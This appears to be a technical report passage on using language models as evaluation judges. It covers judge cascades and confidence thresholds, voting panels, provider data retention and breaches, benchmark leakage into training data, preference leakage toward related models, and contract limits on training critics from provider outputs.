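The cascade kept almost all of GPT-6's accuracy in each test but saved little on the difficult material. This is the right behaviour, because a cheap judge that often fails should pass most of its cases to the next judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an extreme example in which the first judge did little better than chance and passed on 92 to 100 per cent of cases.

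A good first judge also needs a confidence score that shows when it is likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4.1 mini in Jev's place, and its confidence was so uninformative that the cascade cost 62 per cent of GPT-6's fee on RewardBench and 98 per cent on JudgeBench. Qwen3.5-27B, run on the researchers' own machines, reduced the fee to 45 and 81 per cent, not counting the cost of the machines. No confidence threshold helps when a judge is confidently wrong. On open-ended responses with no reference, Jev was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and its confidence did not indicate which verdicts were right.

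The team needs to test the threshold on its own material, and a small test can mislead. For each labelled item, let d be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the strong judge is right, and 0 otherwise. A simple rule is to accept any threshold whose average d is at least −0.02, a loss of at most two percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the strong judge, this rule gave a threshold of 0.7, but the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

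A more cautious rule allows for the size of the sample by requiring

d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of items. On one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed the simple rule. Its lower limit was −4.3 points, so the cautious rule chose 0.95 instead. Li and colleagues estimate that, with about 100 labels, the cautious rule cuts the risk of losing more than two points from about 45 per cent to 5.

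### Why cascades rarely improve accuracy

A cascade differs from its strong judge only on the cases that the cheap judge keeps. If it keeps a share k, and the cheap and strong judges would be right on shares a and b of those cases, the cascade's gain in accuracy is

k × (a − b).

With a threshold of 0.9, Jev kept 77 per cent of Li and colleagues' public test items. It was right on 94.7 per cent of these and GPT-6 was right on 94.4 per cent, so the gain across all items was only about 0.2 points. A larger gain would require a cheap judge that is right, with high confidence, on more of the items that the strong judge gets wrong.

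Rao and Callison-Burch looked for such differences and found few. They took Jev's most confident errors on rubrics with graded levels and checked the verdicts of three cheap general models on the same cases. The general model gave the same wrong answer in 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. More expensive second-stage models made little difference.

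On seven of the nine test sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best general model at less than half the cost. The general models were cheaper when they read the whole rubric in one call, and the cascade then achieved this on only four test sets.

Li and colleagues' second stage added far more to Jev's accuracy, probably because the tasks were different. GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on JudgeBench, where reasoning can show which answer is right. Rao and Callison-Burch used material such as essays and dialogue, where more reasoning helps less if the rubric leaves out a convention that the human graders followed.

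### Panels of small judges

Several cheap judges can also vote on every case. Three judges at GPT-6 Luna's price would cost about $95 for the tournament, compared with $3,150 for GPT-6 Astra at its list price of $10 and $50 per million tokens. If each judge were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90.

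If all three judges in a panel made the same errors, paying for two of them would be a waste. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median verdict of several judges was not significantly more accurate than the best judge in the group in any of their set-ups. A team that already knows which cheap judge is best for its task can therefore save money by using that judge alone. A panel makes more sense when the team has too few human labels to identify the best judge.

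## Data leakage and contract limits with commercial services

Researchers who train their own critics often give "data leakage" as a reason for avoiding GPT-4, usually without saying what they mean. Suppose a hospital has a hosted model grade AI-written clinical notes. The provider, or someone who breaks into its systems, might read the patients' details. The hospital's questions and reference answers might also end up in the provider's training data, and later models would then do well on the test without writing better notes. The judge may also favour a system that was trained on the judge's output. Running the judge on the hospital's own machines would keep the notes and the test private, but the judge could still be biased towards a related model.

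### What a provider keeps

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. It keeps logs to look for abuse, normally for up to 30 days, and these can include prompts and responses. Some services store content for longer.

| OpenAI service | Abuse logs | Other stored content | Zero retention available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions (ordinary requests) | 30 days | None, with a few exceptions | Yes |
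| Responses (ordinary requests) | 30 days | 30 days by default | Yes |
| Batches (work that can wait) | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Evals (running evaluations) | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Fine-tuning | 30 days | Until the customer deletes it | No |

Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't log a customer's prompts and responses. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use it, and it doesn't cover the two services that would suit an evaluator best. A team with confidential material therefore has to send ordinary requests and can't use the batch service to save money.

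Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child abuse material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Staff may then read content that OpenAI's classifiers flag.

The newest models can come with stricter conditions on data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that some recent frontier models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns in content that the customer either stores or holds the encryption keys for. OpenAI's staff receive a warning about the type of activity but cannot see the text. A team that wants the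 strongest available judge should check which conditions apply to that model.

### The court order of 2025

A court order can prevent a provider from keeping its promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 the court ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered API customers without zero retention and users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention.

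OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to hold most of the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites.

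An American lab that used OpenAI's API to judge unpublished answers in June 2025 could not count on OpenAI deleting the data after 30 days. The order concerned outputs, but a critique often quotes the answer it judges. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored data, and that it was not giving the data to the newspaper or the court. The case is ongoing, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* mentions a court order as recent as October 2026.

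### Breaches and broken promises

In November 2025, attackers took data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses and rough locations, but no API requests (including prompts), responses or passwords.

Breaches at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies, were much closer to what an evaluator would fear. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals got in twice in October 2026 and took billing records, access credentials and datasets. One affected customer was Notion, a workspace software company that had used Fireworks for "classification jobs", in which a model sorted chat transcripts to show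 customers how they used AI (Notion, 2026). This is nearly the same work as judging, because the model has to read a whole conversation to return a label.

The stolen data included some of those transcripts, from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. Most had no label showing who wrote them, though a transcript's contents can identify its author. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain Notion's data. However, Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had retained it.

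Customers can rarely check such promises. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes how his team at the security company Dragos tried to. They sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing bait such as a password or web address that existed nowhere else. If anyone later used the password or opened the address, the team knew the prompt had reached someone or something beyond the model.

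Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that attackers had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. At the largest, the attackers copied every request during parts of late October. Some sellers on a marketplace for cheap model access had switched on logging, and a few tried the passwords by hand. A system at a Chinese AI lab opened secret addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. It did so even when the prompts went through American resellers.

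Software may follow links automatically, so an opened address does not prove that a person read the prompt or that a model trained on it. But the bait could not detect anyone who read a prompt and did nothing with it, so the study may have missed many leaks. Dragos did not name the providers.

Three companies have confirmed incidents of their own. At Together AI, a coding agent accidentally published an access token, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts. Novita sent some requests to another company's API because of a routing error. At Phala, an attacker took over a server and could read requests while the model was processing them, so zero retention would not have protected them.

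All three incidents involved rented open-weight models, so open weights alone did not protect the data. Services that route each request to the cheapest host add to the risk because a request may pass through several companies, and Dragos warns that a privacy setting applies only to the first.

### Test questions that become training data

Testing a hosted model requires sending it the questions. Using it as a judge often means sending the reference answers and the rubric too, so a later model trained on those prompts could learn both the solutions and what the graders reward.

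Even a modest leak can distort a score. Suppose a model can really solve 60 per cent of a benchmark, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its expected score is

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68 per cent.

The extra 8 points could easily exceed the true difference between two leading models. Leaked questions can also inflate a judge's score, as Singh and colleagues found with their Mistral judge.

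Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, estimated how much test data researchers had exposed to OpenAI in this way. They collected 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first year after ChatGPT's release and found 212 relevant. For each relevant paper, they worked out which datasets the researchers had used, how much of each, and whether the researchers had used the API or the ChatGPT website. They counted only website use as a leak, because OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations there.

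Ninety of the papers, or 42 per cent, had used the website. Together they exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, including nearly all of the examples in just over half of those datasets. The review includes four datasets for evaluating generated text, the category closest to a critic's work, and researchers had exposed almost all of each. Balloccu and colleagues say the worst case is when researchers include the correct labels, for example by having ChatGPT grade answers against a reference.

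The estimate covers the data OpenAI could have used, and nobody outside the company knows how much it did use. Balloccu and colleagues also assumed that researchers had used a whole dataset unless their paper mentioned sampling, which may raise the total. They cite one study in which ChatGPT improved on a benchmark after researchers had exposed the benchmark to it, but an updated model may improve for other reasons. They left a direct test of the effect for later work.

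A provider would struggle to remove such data even if it wanted to. Researchers wrap test questions in instructions, shorten them or alter the wording, so a search for exact copies misses many. Outsiders also have trouble detecting the leak. The usual check is whether a model can recite the benchmark, but a model can benefit from training on a question without memorising it, and some providers block outputs that closely match their training data.

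The risk of leakage therefore depends on whether researchers use the ChatGPT website or the API. Many early researchers had to use the website, because OpenAI released the ChatGPT API only on 1 March 2023. Some kept using it for months afterwards, often because it was free. OpenAI now commits not to train on API data by default, so test leakage is unlikely when a team calls a judge through the API, provided that nobody on the team has opted in to sharing data or tries out the prompts in a personal ChatGPT account.

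Unpublished test data may still be sent to a commercial provider. Ruan and colleagues withhold the data for four of the eleven tasks in ExpertLongBench, which protects it from models that train on web text. But they used GPT-4o to turn most of the references into checklists and to judge the answers, so much of the unpublished data went to OpenAI. Under the API rules, it should not have been used for training, but keeping it secret depends on OpenAI as well as the researchers.

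### Judges that favour related models

The third kind of leakage can arise when developers train a new model on answers written by a stronger model, as they often do. The new model picks up the stronger model's style and layout. If the stronger model or a closely related one later acts as judge, it may favor answers with those features. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect.

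The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each model's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The trained student models then answered questions from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and each of the three teacher models judged the students against each other in pairs.

Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when model j is the judge, and let A_i be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for teachers i and j is

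½ × [(W(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (W(j, j) − A_j) / A_j].

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 62 per cent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38 per cent when Gemini does. The average is 50 per cent, so the first fraction is 12 / 50 = 0.24. If ties are left out, Gemini's student wins the remaining comparisons, so the second fraction is also 0.24 and the score is 24 per cent. That is close to the measured result for this pair, so changing the judge could reverse the ranking of the two students.

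| Preference leakage score, per cent | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The score shows that each of two judges rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but it doesn't show which judge is biased. Both of the pairs with high scores include Gemini. Perhaps only Gemini favoured its student, or perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have such similar preferences that each rated the other's student as highly as its own. In the second case, both could be biased and their score as a pair would still be close to zero.

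A smaller test with human labels gives better evidence about GPT-4. Li and colleagues chose pairs in which one answer came from a model they count as GPT-4's student, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 preferred answers that humans had judged worse 17.8 percentage points more often when they came from the student than when they came from the other models. Some of this gap may reflect a general preference for the style of such models, whichever model's outputs they were trained on.

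The effect weakened as the judges became less closely related to the teachers. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 23.6 per cent when the teachers were the judges, 8.9 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 2.8 per cent with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score also depended on the kind of training, and was 5.2 per cent when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices.

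Training a critic on GPT-4's critiques does not remove the problem, because the critic may learn GPT-4's preferences along with its method. Li and colleagues' definition of the problem includes a judge trained on the teacher's outputs, but their experiment tested inheritance by the models being judged. They trained one model on a judge's answers, had it write new answers, and trained a second model on those. The judges still favoured these second-generation students, with scores of 19.3 and 22.3 per cent in two versions of the test. Preferences can evidently survive an extra round of training, so it is reasonable to expect that CritiqueLLM or Prometheus would favour models that learned from GPT-4, although this experiment does not show it.

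A critic trained on outcomes does not get its rewards from a commercial model, but its base model may have learned from such a model's answers before that training began. Such links are hard to rule out because developers often do not disclose their training data. The judges cannot help either, because when Li and colleagues asked them to recognise answers from their own student models, they did about as well as guessing. The students' styles did differ, since a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time.

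Some countermeasures work fairly well. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. In the test with human labels, telling GPT-4 about the bias did not help, but adjusting its verdicts using a separate set of examples reduced the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

### Training a critic on a provider's outputs

Contracts can also limit what a team does with the critiques it receives. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. Whether this covers training a critic on those outputs probably depends on what the critic is for.

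A university lab that uses a small critic to rank models for its own research hardly competes with OpenAI. A company that sells access to its critic can less easily claim that it doesn't compete, since OpenAI offers its own evaluation service. The restriction most plausibly applies when a chatbot developer uses the critic to supply rewards. The chatbot then learns from GPT-4's judgments, even if it is never trained on GPT-4's answers. Huang and colleagues' superalignment scheme similarly uses a critic to improve a learner model. A team that publishes its critic's weights also can't control who uses them for training.

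A dispute over distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) has drawn attention to these terms. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

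The accusations concern general models, and CritiqueLLM's 36,000 training examples are minor by comparison. But collecting critiques is still distillation, and the provider sees thousands of automated requests in the same format for detailed explanations. A provider that looks for distillation might block such a project even if its terms allow it. Asking for written permission is safest. A team can also use an open-weight teacher, if its licence allows training on its outputs.

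### What contracts and local models can solve

Defenders of hosted judges argue that business customers can negotiate much better protection than ordinary users get. The court order supports them, because customers with zero retention were exempt and OpenAI had no stored text to preserve for them. Running a commercial model in a private cloud account can also reduce the number of companies that handle each request. The customer still has to trust whoever operates the machines, and the Fireworks case shows that even with a contract, a customer may not learn of a failure until after a breach.

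A team that runs an open-weight judge on its own machines keeps its confidential data and test questions from providers, unless it publishes them or someone breaks into its systems. The team then needs to protect its own logs as carefully as it would expect a provider to, because a judge's log holds every question, answer and reference in one place.

A locally hosted judge may still have seen a public benchmark during its original training, and it may still favour models trained with the same teacher models. The contract restrictions also apply if a team trained its local critic on a hosted model's critiques.
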